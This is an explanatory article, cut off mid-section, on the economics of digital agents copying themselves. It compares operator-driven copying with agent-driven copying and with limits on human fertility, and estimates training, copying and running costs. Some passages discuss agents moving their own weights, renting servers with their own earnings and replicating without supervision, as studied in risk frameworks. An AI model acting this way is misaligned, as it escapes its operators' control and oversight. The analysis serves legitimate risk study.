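# Self-replication of digital agents under competition: incentives to copy and limits on copying

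## What counts as reproduction for a digital agent

Self-replication of digital agents means making more working agents from existing ones by copying or rebuilding their software. A digital agent is a program that pursues tasks over many steps with some independence. Today it is usually a language model (an AI system that produces text) connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Some economists and philosophers also write about a hypothetical kind of agent, a computer emulation of a particular human brain.

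A computer can copy a trained program in minutes, and the copy can immediately do whatever the original could, whereas people reproduce slowly and their children are born without their skills. The number of agents running is still limited, because each one uses chips and electricity that somebody has to pay for. How large such a population would grow under competition, and what sort of agents it would contain, depends a good deal on who makes the copies and why. Writers on the subject use "replication" for several different events, and the answers to both questions differ among them.

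### Von Neumann's machine

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-reproducing machine in the late 1940s, when no computer could have run one. In 1949 lectures, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he imagined an automaton floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, which it picks up and assembles. Such a machine could copy a finished object by inspecting it, but von Neumann thought it simpler to start from a written description. The history *From Idea to Reality* explains that his design had three units: a builder that follows the description on a tape, a copier that duplicates the tape, and a controller that coordinates them. Given a tape that describes the machine itself, the machine produces a second machine with its own tape. Because the copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, the description doesn't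 have to contain a description of itself, and another inside that, without end. An accidental change on the tape passes to the offspring, so such machines can evolve.

Later researchers built replicators out of ordinary computer code. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) traces this work from von Neumann through the programs Tierra and Avida. Von Neumann left fuel and energy out of his design. That omission matters more for economics than for logic, because no replicator supplies everything it uses. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) gives the examples of viruses, which use the machinery of a host cell, and people, who need a mate and certain amino acids in their diet. An agent that runs in somebody else's data centre depends on outside resources in a similar way.

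### The parts of a coding agent

A firm that repairs other companies' software might use a coding agent that reads a bug report, searches the code for the fault, writes a change, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The firm is the agent's operator. It decides whether the agent runs, receives what the agent earns and pays the running cost, which is the cost of keeping one agent working for a given time.

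The agent consists of a model and a harness. The model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so copying them copies the model. The harness consists of the instructions, tools, and stored memory around the model, and the routines that connect them. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) writes an agent as a pair, *a* = (*m*, *h*), where *m* is the model and *h* is the harness, and counts the agent as changed whenever either part changes. Two different agents can therefore share one model. For example, the firm might have one agent that fixes bugs and another that reviews the fixes, with the same weights but different instructions.

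An instance is one running agent, and many instances can run from one set of weights. A copy is a new instance that starts with the same weights and instructions as an existing agent, and the same memory if that agent has one. A variant is a descendant that differs from its parent in weights, instructions or settings that it can pass on.

The definition of a copy requires a match only when an instance starts. Two instances that match exactly on Monday will have repaired different customers' code by Friday, and their stored notes will differ. If the firm wipes the notes after each job, later instances don't inherit these differences. If it loads one instance's notes into every instance it starts the following week, the notes act as inherited instructions, and the firm is now running variants of Monday's agent even though the weights haven't changed.

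The firm may rent access to a model whose weights stay on the developer's machines. It can then start as many instances as the developer will serve, but it cannot copy the model, and the developer can end the firm's access.

### Four events with one name

At the bug-fixing firm, a statement that "the agent replicated" could refer to any of the following.

| Event | Who decides | Who pays | What the new agent inherits |
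|---|---|---|---|
| Another instance starts from the same weights | The operator, or scheduling software that follows the operator's rule | The operator | Weights and instructions, plus any memory the operator loads |
| The weights move to another machine | Whoever has access to the file: usually the developer or operator, possibly a thief or the agent | Whoever pays for the receiving machine, knowingly or not | The weights exactly; the harness only if it travels too |
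| Somebody makes a modified successor | The developer or operator who chooses which changes to keep; sometimes an agent proposes them | Whoever funds the training and testing | Whatever the change leaves alone, and sometimes what the parent has learned |
| The agent pays for its own new server | The agent, within the limits of its account and access | The agent, out of its earnings | Whatever the agent can install there, possibly with some of its money |

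Starting another instance is routine. The firm can set a rule that adds an instance whenever more than ten bug reports are waiting, and from then on neither a person nor the agent decides on any particular copy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, treat fast and exact reproduction as one of the most basic features of software, so long as hardware is available. They add that an operator can delete an agent and immediately replace it with a fully formed one of the newest edition, so a firm might start thousands of instances in a week and end with no more than it had before.

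Moving weights does not necessarily produce a running agent, because a weight file does nothing until somebody supplies chips and the software to run it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets a stricter standard for self-replication, requiring the agent to deploy a complete, working replica, with its weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. A backup fails that test, and so does a theft by a human intruder. Moving weights may also leave the number of agents unchanged, as when a firm transfers its agent to a cheaper data centre and deletes the old files.

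Hintze points out that a lineage that only duplicates its weight file cannot evolve, because it has no inherited differences for selection to act on. Differences enter when somebody makes a modified successor. The easiest way to do this is to leave the weights unchanged. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), the model stays frozen while a search procedure takes an existing agent as the parent, proposes new harnesses for it and tests the resulting candidates. After a number of generations, a selection rule picks one champion from all the saved versions. The champion may work quite differently from the original agent, even though its weights are the same.

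A developer can also pass on skill by training. Biologists associate the inheritance of abilities acquired during a parent's lifetime with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and living things mostly lack it. It is an ordinary option for AI systems, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses "Lamarckian evolution" for learned improvements that later models or agents inherit. How much skill is passed on depends heavily on the method. Copying a model's file passes on all of it, but training a new network on the model's output can pass on much less. Hintze trained a blank network on the output of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. After two billion tokens (fragments of text) and about two days on a data-centre chip, the new network beat chance on a set of benchmark tests by about a third of its parent's margin.

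The agent that rents its own server is the most striking of these cases and has the least evidence behind it. Suppose the coding agent sold its repairs directly, kept the fees and used them to install itself on a second machine. It would then be both operator and worker, because it would decide to make the copy, pay for it and collect what it earns. The closest example in the research is an experiment in *Economy of Minds* (2026), in which agents trade with one another while solving problems. Those that create value for later steps accumulate wealth, survive longer and become more likely to seed modified descendants. So earnings can influence which language-model agents reproduce, at least where researchers have built the market and provide the computers. An agent would need much more than this to hold money and pay for hosting in the outside world.

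### Copying by the operator and copying by the agent

A firm's profit motive is enough to multiply agents that have no wish to be copied, much as chickens are numerous because farmers profit from them. Suppose an instance of the coding agent brings in $5 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run. As long as there are more bugs to fix at that price, the firm gains $3 an hour from each instance it adds. It would run the same number of instances if the agent were indifferent to being copied or had no wants at all.

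*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) uses this difference to distinguish two ways AI might evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control which agents get copied. In an ecosystem scenario, agents copy themselves, and the environment, rather than a person, determines which lineages last. The firm with its waiting bug reports is a breeder, even if it doesn't see itself as one, because it keeps the agents that earn money and drops the others.

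A breeder's control can also weaken. According to a figure in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeders selected farm animals and crops for traits that left human control over their reproduction intact, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may weaken that control. Maarten Boudry, in a commentary on *Evolvable AI*, accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thinks the paper overstates how close it is. Müller and colleagues, in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), answer that breeding can go wrong even while people remain in charge, because breeders can only judge a complex system by its behaviour in tests, and a rare catastrophic failure may never show up there. That worry about breeding is reasonable, but it does little to settle how close uncontrolled evolution is.

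In practice the line between breeder and ecosystem is blurry. In one scenario in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an agent must balance the load on a group of servers, and the researchers watch whether it replicates itself. If a firm's coding agent did this, the firm would have set the goal and be paying for the servers, but the agent would have chosen to copy itself. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the breeder and ecosystem categories useful but argue that regulators will struggle to apply them without measurable thresholds. A rough substitute is to ask who could have prevented the copy by refusing, which in the load-balancing case is either the firm or the agent, but only the operator when a scheduling rule starts the instance.

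The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. An experiment on whether an agent tries to copy itself is relevant to the ecosystem scenario, but it provides very little evidence about how many agents firms will choose to run, which depends on prices and running costs. Similarly, removing an agent's inclination to copy itself does not change the operator's inclination to copy it.

### Emulations and the theory written for them

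Much of the economic theory of copied workers concerns emulations, hypothetical programs that each reproduce a particular human brain closely enough to work as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson calls them "ems" and describes a society of them in his book *The Age of Em*. Karnofsky (2021) draws on that book in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. He assumes that "digital people" are just like us, conscious and with human rights, and can do most of what humans can, but that they live in virtual environments, run at various speeds and are easy to copy.

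Like an emulated worker, the coding agent can be copied cheaply, and its copies inherit its skills, though they may not inherit all of its experience. A copy of an emulated accountant would have the accountant's twenty years of experience, including the memory of every client. A copy of the coding agent has everything the model learned in training, but it keeps only the parts of the agent's later work that the firm has stored and chosen to load.

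Motives are less likely to carry over from emulations to language models. An emulation would have the wants of the person it came from, who might be ambitious, fear deletion, or dislike the thought of a double. Karnofsky describes digital people who copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem, then make many copies of the most successful version. They do this for human reasons, which a language model may not share. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one, and somebody who held the latter view might not think of copying as having offspring.

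An emulation with human motives might not control its own copying, either. Karnofsky also considers a world with the rule "Whoever owns a server can run whatever they want on it", where owners could copy people and force the copies to work. The server's owner would then decide how many copies to make, much as with the coding agent.

An emulation's claim to wages may not carry over to the coding agent at all. An emulation with a person's legal rights could take a job, keep the pay and spend its savings on hardware for a copy, whereas the coding agent's fees go to the firm. Shulman and Bostrom, citing Hanson, describe wages falling towards the bare cost of running a machine mind, but those wages are income for the mind that earns them. For the coding agent, the closest equivalent is the price the firm charges for a repair. If rival firms push that price down to the running cost, the firm loses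 its profit, but the agent loses no income because it had none.

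## Limits on human reproduction and their counterparts in software

Rival firms can push the price of a software repair down towards the running cost because each can keep adding instances. Human workers don't multiply as readily when wages are good. Biology limits how fast people can reproduce, children need food and their parents' time, and most people now want only a few children. Some of these limits don't apply to software, while others apply in a different form.

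### How fast people can multiply

Demographers usually summarise fertility by the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have over her life if she had them at today's rate for each age. For the upper end of the human range, they use the Hutterites, an Anabaptist community that lives in largely isolated colonies in North America. The Hutterites opposed birth control and kept detailed family records, which their preachers checked. According to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*, married women in the generations born up to the early 1900s had around ten children each. *High Fertility of Old Colony Mennonites in Mexico* (Felt, Ridley and colleagues, 1990) gives a median of 10.4 live births for the Hutterites and 9.5 for the Mennonites in the study. The demographer Michel Garenne writes in *Fertility of Ultra-Orthodox Jews in USA* that the Hutterites still hold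 the world record for fertility within marriage.

The record is not much higher because a woman's fertile years are few and each birth uses up a good part of them. *Habitat suitability and the genetic structure of human populations*, which models Ice Age hunter-gatherers, assumes a reproductive span of 25 years, from adolescence to about 40. Ten births in 25 years means one every two and a half years. Pregnancy takes nine months of that. After the birth, a woman's periods stop for a time, usually longer if she breastfeeds, and then the couple may need several months to conceive again. These last two periods vary more in length than pregnancy does, as *Determinants of inter birth interval among married women* points out, and the differences add up over a marriage. Garenne calculates that married ultra-Orthodox women in the United States have children at a rate 25% below the Hutterites', which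 corresponds to intervals a third longer. Total fertility rates in hunter-gatherer groups range from 2.6 to 8.0, with a median of about 4.3, so most of these groups are much further below the record.

Suppose that of a woman's ten children five are daughters, that four of the five survive to become mothers, and that a generation lasts 25 years. The number of women after *t* years is then

*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) × 4^(*t*/25).

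The population quadruples every 25-year generation, so it doubles every 12.5 years and grows about 5.7% a year. If all five daughters survived and had families of the same size, it would double in just under 11 years, which is roughly the shortest doubling time the Hutterite record implies. The Hutterites grew more slowly, because women who go on having children into their forties are older than 25 at the average birth, and not every daughter marries. In their fastest period they grew about 4% a year, doubling in a little under 18 years.

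Through most of history, deaths offset nearly all births. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, estimate birth and death rates for 186 countries over more than 250 years. Before mortality began to fall, a typical country had 30 to 34 deaths per thousand people each year, and its birth rate was only slightly higher. World population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the early 1960s, a rate that doubles a population in about 35 years. It is now below 1%.

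### Why richer people need not have more children

The fall in growth since the 1960s is the last stage of the demographic transition, the shift from high mortality and fertility to low levels of both. Deaths usually fall first and births follow after a delay, during which the population grows quickly. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner estimate that Denmark's death rate began to fall in 1834 and its birth rate only in 1886. The earliest completed declines in fertility took more than 150 years on average, while those that began between 1960 and 1990 took about 35.

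World fertility was about five children per woman in 1950, according to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts it at 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 now. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick adjusted the United Nations figures for recent birth registrations and estimated no more than 2.19 for 2026. They estimate that the world needs about 2.20 to keep its population stable in the long run, but acknowledge that the gap is within measurement error.

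Incomes rose enormously over the same period, so a shortage of food or money can't be holding fertility down today, though such shortages once mattered. *With the Help of Kin?*, a study of Dutch households between 1842 and 1920, describes how young children strain the household because they consume before they produce anything, and how pregnancy takes energy from the mother and can endanger her health. Couples of the time spaced births by prolonged breastfeeding, abstinence and withdrawal.

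The best-known economic explanation of why richer parents don't simply have more children comes from Gary Becker, who developed it partly with H. Gregg Lewis. Parents choose the number of children and also how much to spend on each, which economists call the "quality" of the children. In a simple version, a family with income *I* faces the budget

*I* = *c* + *p* × *n* × *q*,

where *c* is what the parents spend on themselves, *n* is the number of children, *q* is the amount of schooling, housing and so on that each child gets, and *p* is the price of one unit of it. Since *n* and *q* multiply each other, an additional child costs *p* × *q*, and the more the parents give each child, the more expensive another one becomes. Take a couple who spend $10,000 a year on each of three children. If they grow richer and come to think that a child ought to have $20,000 a year, a fourth child would cost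 twice what it would have cost before. Had they been richer from the start, they might have stopped at two, and they would still have spent more on children in total ($40,000 rather than $30,000).

Parents' time has a similar effect. A surgeon who takes a year off to look after a baby gives up a year of a surgeon's pay, so a higher wage makes children easier to afford but also makes each one cost more. Which effect is larger depends on the family. When child mortality falls, parents no longer need many births to be fairly sure that some children will survive. *Population decline* (Aitken, 2024) connects this with the choice of small families.

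Becker's argument shows that fertility can fall as incomes rise, but it doesn't fully explain why fertility fell when it did. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner found that income per head is a poor predictor of the year in which a country's fertility starts to decline. On a standard measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, income alone scores 0.08. Adding the number of other countries where the decline had already started raises the score to 0.36, and countries that are close in both geography and language have the strongest influence. This looks like the spread of a norm, although their data can't separate norms from contraception or government policy spreading along the same routes. Kearney and Levine reach a compatible view of rich countries, attributing falling fertility to "shifting priorities" more than to income or the price of raising children. They also note that modest subsidies have had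 only modest effects.

In the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent decline in fertility is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Explanations that rely on highly paid parents do not easily account for this pattern. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life makes "a third child expensive and childlessness cheap". Sear, Lawson and colleagues reviewed the field in *Understanding variation in human fertility* (2016) and judged that researchers knew far more about how fertility varies than about why, which still seems right.

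Whatever the deeper cause, the number of children people have in most countries today is limited by how many they want. The Amish show this clearly, since they live in a rich country with modern hospitals nearby. *Amish fertility in the United States* compares marital fertility rates, which count the children a woman would have if she were married throughout her fertile years. The rate is 4.1 for the general population and between 7.1 and 11.2 for the Amish, depending on the data source and how the researchers identify who is Amish.

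### Whether selection will bring large families back

If some people want large families and their children share that preference, they should make up a growing share of each generation. Burger and DeLong (2016) use this argument in *What if fertility decline is not permanent?* to challenge the usual assumption that fertility stays low once it has fallen. They point out that genes influence fertility to some extent and that fertility also responds to social and ecological conditions, so they see no reason to treat the decline as irreversible.

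Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, tried to put numbers on the idea. They took the United Nations' projection method, in which fertility ends up hovering around a long-run average, and replaced that last stage with a formula that breeders use for inherited traits:

change in fertility per generation = *h*² × (*θ* − *f*).

Here *f* is the average number of children per woman and *θ* is the average number of children in the family a child comes from. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in fertility that genes account for. *θ* is larger than *f* because it counts each family once per child, which gives bigger families more weight. If five women have one child each and five have three, the average woman has two. But fifteen of the twenty children come from families of three, so the average child comes from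 a family of 2.5.

Estimates of heritability in modern populations are mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page used 0.3. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, in which *θ* always exceeds *f* by exactly one child. Together these choices add 0.3 children per woman in every generation after a country has completed its transition, however low its fertility is at the start. This raises the forecast for world fertility at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21, and for population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion.

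That steady rise follows from the model's assumptions. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) object in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that the model conflicts with half a century of falling fertility in developed countries. By 2026, world fertility had also reached about the level that Collins and Page projected for the late 2090s. They warned that cultural change could speed up or slow down the recovery, and so far it seems to have outweighed any effect of selection.

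Arenberg and colleagues also offer a simple test of when inherited fertility is enough to sustain a population. Let *F* be the number of daughters per woman in a high-fertility group, and *p* the share of those daughters who grow up to have large families themselves. If nobody joins from outside, the group multiplies by *p* × *F* each generation, so it shrinks whenever

*p* × *F* < 1.

In their example, women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each and 80% of those daughters stay in the group, so each woman has an average of 0.96 daughters who stay. Other women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters join the high-fertility group. Even with these new members, the whole population eventually shrinks by about 1.3% a generation. But if 82% of the high-fertility group's daughters stayed instead of 80%, the population would slowly grow.

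A group like the Hutterites does much better on this test. If each woman has four surviving daughters, half the daughters could leave the high-fertility way of life and the group would still double every generation. Anyone who expects even such groups to decline has to think they will come to want fewer children, and Arenberg and colleagues have some evidence for this. Fertility fell in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries and in all sixteen subgroups of Indian women they examined. In the United States, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than women born in the 1940s, among the religious and non-religious alike. Even the Hutterites had fewer children after 1950, as more of them married late or not at all.

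The economist Tom Vogl finds that as a country's fertility approaches replacement, family size in one generation becomes a better predictor of family size in the next, which counteracts further decline. But Arenberg and colleagues cite his survey results as showing that the overall effect has been small. Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, are concerned with a different trait, the biological ability to have children. They argue that a few generations of relaxed selection are enough to reduce it, which would work against a recovery.

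Inheritance alone clearly doesn't guarantee that a group with large families will come to dominate. A group could still do so if it kept both its large families and its children's loyalty for long enough, but at 25 years a generation, with children free to live differently from their parents, that would take a long time.

### What changes when the offspring is a copy

The following table compares each of these limits with its nearest counterpart for a digital agent.

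| Limit on people | Counterpart for a digital agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and the gap between births | Starting an instance takes minutes, and many can start at once | Vanishes |
| Need for a partner | One agent is enough | Vanishes |
| Growing up and schooling | An exact copy begins with the skills of the original | Vanishes, except when a developer trains a new model |
| Fertile years | A stored file of weights doesn't age | Vanishes while the file and suitable machines exist |
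| Death | Shutdown, hardware failure or replacement by a newer model | Changes form: an operator with a backup can restart the agent |
| Food | Electricity and chips | Changes form |
| Parents' time | Time that people spend setting up agents and checking their work | Changes form |
| How many children the parents want | Whatever inclination to copy itself the agent has, if any | Depends on design and training |

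The time people take to grow up is probably the biggest difference between human reproduction and copying software. Shulman and Bostrom remark that people need nine months merely "to produce a drooling baby", and genes carry none of what a parent has learned. A surgeon's daughter who wants to be a surgeon needs about thirty years of growing and study, much of it with teachers who already know the material.

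A copied agent doesn't need a childhood to learn its skills, because they come with the weights. If training took three months, the copies don't have to repeat it. A new instance may still have to read a customer's code before repairing it, but this is a short orientation, like an experienced worker's first morning at a new firm.

Copying also breaks the link between number and quality in Becker's budget. A family pays for schooling again with every child, which is why *n* and *q* multiply. A developer pays for training once, so the cost of *n* equally skilled agents is roughly

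*T* + *n* × *r*,

where *T* is the cost of training and *r* the running cost of one instance. Spending more on training improves every copy without making the next copy more expensive, as long as the better model needs no more computing to run. Often it does need more, and then part of the trade-off returns, because the same chips can run either many small models or a few large ones.

The software counterpart of the wish to have offspring is harder to identify. In people, the wish comes from evolution and upbringing, and governments have found it difficult to change. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers could give digital minds almost any preference, even one as trivial as wanting somebody to press a particular red button at least once. By the same reasoning, a designer could make an agent that wants as many copies of itself as possible, or one that doesn't care. Current training is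 not precise enough to guarantee either, and experiments are needed to find out what today's agents are inclined to do. If an agent did have such a wish, an exact copy would start with it too. The share *p* in Arenberg and colleagues' formula would therefore be 1 when the copy starts, whereas a high-fertility human group loses some of its children in every generation.

Because agents lack many of the limits on human reproduction, their growth is soon limited by the available computing rather than by the speed of copying. A single ancestor needs ten doublings to become 1,024. At the 12.5-year doubling time worked out above, people would take 125 years. An agent whose population doubled every ten minutes would take an hour and forty minutes, but only if 1,024 machines' worth of computing were available and someone paid for it. Once the agents have filled the available machines, their number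 can grow only as fast as people add hardware or engineers find ways to run more agents on each chip.

The supply of hardware can itself grow quickly by human standards. Shulman and Bostrom expect manufacturers to keep building hardware as long as its output covers the cost of making it, and they think population changes that would take people centuries could then happen within a fraction of a lifetime. Karnofsky writes that more computing requires raw materials, research and design, manufacturing, and energy, and argues that digital people could eventually do or direct all of this work with the help of robots. The agents would then produce their own equivalent of food. For now, people have to dig the mines and build the chip factories and power stations, which takes years.

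## What it costs to make and run another copy

The formula *T* + *n* × *r*, for the cost of *n* equally skilled agents, has no term for the copying itself. Adding one gives

*T* + *m* × *c* + *n* × *r*,

where *c* is the cost of putting the weights on one more machine and *m* is the number of machines that hold them. The middle term is so small that leaving it out rarely matters. One machine can also run many instances from a single set of weights, so *m* is usually much smaller than *n*.

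### Training, copying and running

Training is the largest cost, and the developer pays it before the first instance does any work. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of that size would then need about 350 million chip-hours and cost about $700 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. That comes to $700,000 per instance if the developer runs a thousand instances and $700 if it runs a million, while someone who downloads published weights pays nothing for training.

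Copying takes minutes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 10^12 bytes, or 1 terabyte. There are eight bits in a byte, so a link that carries 10 gigabits a second needs

8 × 10^12 / 10^10 = 800 seconds,

or a little over 13 minutes. On a home connection of 100 megabits a second, the same file would take about 22 hours. Each machine that has the file can send it on, so the number of machines with the weights could double every 13 minutes or so. If the receiving machine rents for $20 an hour, it costs about $4.50 to keep it waiting for the file.

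The running cost depends mainly on how many tokens the agent produces. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post on 01.me, assumes an agent that writes 100 tokens a second, or 360,000 an hour. At $15 per million tokens, the post's price for output from GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, an hour of work would cost $5.40, which is more than the copying did. The same hour would cost $9 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 15 cents with DeepSeek V3.2, a cheaper open model.

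These figures cover only the text the agent writes. It also has to read its instructions, the customer's code and its own earlier steps repeatedly. 01.me treats this reading as almost free because a server can store text it has already processed, but providers usually charge something for it. In one real project, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety research problem for a total of 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 of computing. That is about $22.50 per agent-hour, a good deal more than the figures above, though the total may include the agents' experiments as well as their own reasoning.

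### Why the first instance on a machine costs the most

To produce a token, a chip has to move the model's weights from its memory to its arithmetic circuits, which takes longer than the arithmetic itself. Once the weights are there, the chip can compute the next token for many instances at once, which engineers call batching.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* simplifies the timing by assuming that each step takes as long as the slower of the two jobs, moving data or computing. If moving the weights takes a time *D*, and computing one instance's next token takes a time *C*, then a step for *B* instances takes

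max(*D*, *B* × *C*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *D* is 25 milliseconds, *C* is 0.25 milliseconds, and the machine rents for $20 an hour.

| Instances on the machine | Time per step | Tokens a second for each | Tokens a second in total | Cost per instance-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 40 | 40 | $20.00 |
| 10 | 25 ms | 40 | 400 | $2.00 |
| 100 | 25 ms | 40 | 4,000 | $0.20 |
| 200 | 50 ms | 20 | 4,000 | $0.10 |

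The first instance costs $20 an hour because it requires renting a whole machine. The next 99 add nothing to the rent and don't slow the first one down. Beyond 100, the arithmetic takes longer than moving the weights, so each further instance slows all the others. Each of the 200 instances in the last row costs half as much per hour as it would with 100, but also does half as much work, so the cost per token is the same.

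A firm with only a few bugs to fix would therefore waste most of its own machine's capacity. It does better to buy tokens from a provider, which fills the rest of each machine with other customers' instances. A firm with thousands of bugs has enough work to fill a machine by itself.

Memory usually limits how many instances a machine can run. The instances share the weights, but each needs its own space for the text it is working with, and agents work with a lot of text. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports on recorded sessions of coding agents fixing problems in public software projects. A session runs for up to 200 turns, and the model takes in about 27,000 tokens on an average turn and up to 131,000 on the longest. SemiAnalysis, which researches the chip industry, notes that such long sessions strain the chips' fast memory, so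 operators have to move some of the stored text to slower memory.

If a machine has 1,500 gigabytes of fast memory and the weights take up 1,000, the remaining 500 can hold 100 instances that need 5 gigabytes each, or only 25 that need 20. Copies can save a little memory because instances that start with identical instructions can share one stored version of them, and need separate space only as their work diverges.

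### How many instances the world's chips can run

When memory is not the tighter limit, the greatest number of instances is

*N* = *R* / *q*,

where *R* is the number of tokens a second that the available machines can produce and *q* is the number that each instance needs.

A post on 01.me estimates how many agents a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips can run at 100 tokens a second each, which it gives as the speed of leading agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The server produces about 3,000 tokens a second at its peak. The operator keeps half of that in reserve for busy periods, which leaves 1,500, enough for 15 agents. The post puts the world's stock of AI chips in early 2026 at the equivalent of 6 million H200s and assumes that 60% of them run models rather than train them. That is equivalent to 450,000 of these servers, which could run about 6.8 million agents at once.

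This is one author's rough estimate, and the post gives no measurement to support the figure of 3,000 tokens a second. The speed each agent needs matters just as much. Artificial Analysis tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, on the H200 and several newer chips, adding agents to each system until their speed fell below a target of 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second. If a server always produced 1,500 usable tokens a second, it could run 75 agents at 20 tokens a second, 25 at 60 or 8 at 180. The real differences should be larger, because a server that has to answer each agent quickly has to use smaller batches and produces fewer tokens in total. The newer Nvidia systems could also run many more agents than the H200, both per chip and per megawatt.

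The limit of 6.8 million applies to agents running at the same moment. The digital employees in 01.me's post work 40 hours a week, but a server runs for 168. If the agents worked in shifts, the same chips could support about four times as many, or 28 million.

Other estimates are higher. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents that use efficient open models. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI alone could run tens of millions of digital workers, though only for a narrow set of tasks. If each worker needed as much computing as a human brain, which Epoch AI takes as 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI could run only about 100,000 on the same chips.

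Published estimates of the maximum number of agents range from 100,000 for one company to billions for the world. Most of that range comes from disagreement about how much computing power one agent needs, which depends on the model and the work. Counts of existing chips are much less uncertain.

### What has become cheaper

The computing an agent needs also falls over time, as engineers find ways to get the same results from smaller models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used language model prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running each model through tests of science, mathematics and programming. Among the best-value models, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold each year. They attribute about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

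Over the same period, the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and wrote out more reasoning before they answered. If these trends continue, a job that costs $10 today would cost $1 or $2 next year at the same quality. An operator who always uses the best model available would pay $30 to $180 for better work.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures something closer to an ordinary price index, using the list prices of models of all kinds. Individual models that stayed on sale fell in price by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Adjusted for capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). All of that decline came from new models that launched at roughly the price of the weaker ones they surpassed. There was no measurable fall in the first seven months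 of 2026.

The 7% annual price decline applies to an operator who wants another copy of an agent it already has, because the copy needs the same model. At that rate, the $5.40 hour would cost about $5.00 a year later. At the 40% rate, an equally capable agent built on a newer model would cost about $3.25. Falling prices therefore give the operator a reason to run more agents, but often not more copies of the old one.

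A lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots, 1,000 times as many for coding tasks according to a study by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reported in Quartz (2026). Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but found no clear change in either direction. The revised version of the paper withdraws a result for tasks that the first version had reported. The main difficulty was that the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months.

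Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI find a much steeper trend, with the cost of a given level of performance falling about 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Zhu's task data don't contradict this, because they include only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest at some level of performance. Zhu also gives every model on the market equal weight, whereas Emberson and Roodman, like Gundlach and colleagues, estimate the cost for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that reaches a given score.

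Test scores are an imperfect guide to useful work, however. Zhu found signs in six of nine benchmarks that newer models may have seen the questions in training. If that is why cheap new models score well, the price of real work has fallen more slowly than the price of a given test score. The price of equal performance has clearly fallen, but a firm working out how many agents it can afford shouldn't count on a 13-fold saving on its own jobs.

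Firms have also been giving agents longer jobs. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that the number of tokens per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years, while the length of tasks that agents can do grew exponentially, and he asks what their work now costs per hour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the cost of a task has risen only because tasks have become longer. For tasks that frontier models complete half the time, it estimates that using a model costs about 3% of what a person would charge, with no upward trend. Someone still has to check which attempts succeeded, and that can take a lot of time.

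### How long an agent would need to pay for a copy

Suppose an agent could keep what it earned and spend it on another copy. If setting up the copy costs *K* and the agent has *s* dollars left each hour after paying its own running cost, it needs

*K* / *s* hours

to save enough. This is the agent's reproduction time. The amounts below are illustrative, and whether a copy would find enough work to earn its keep is a separate matter.

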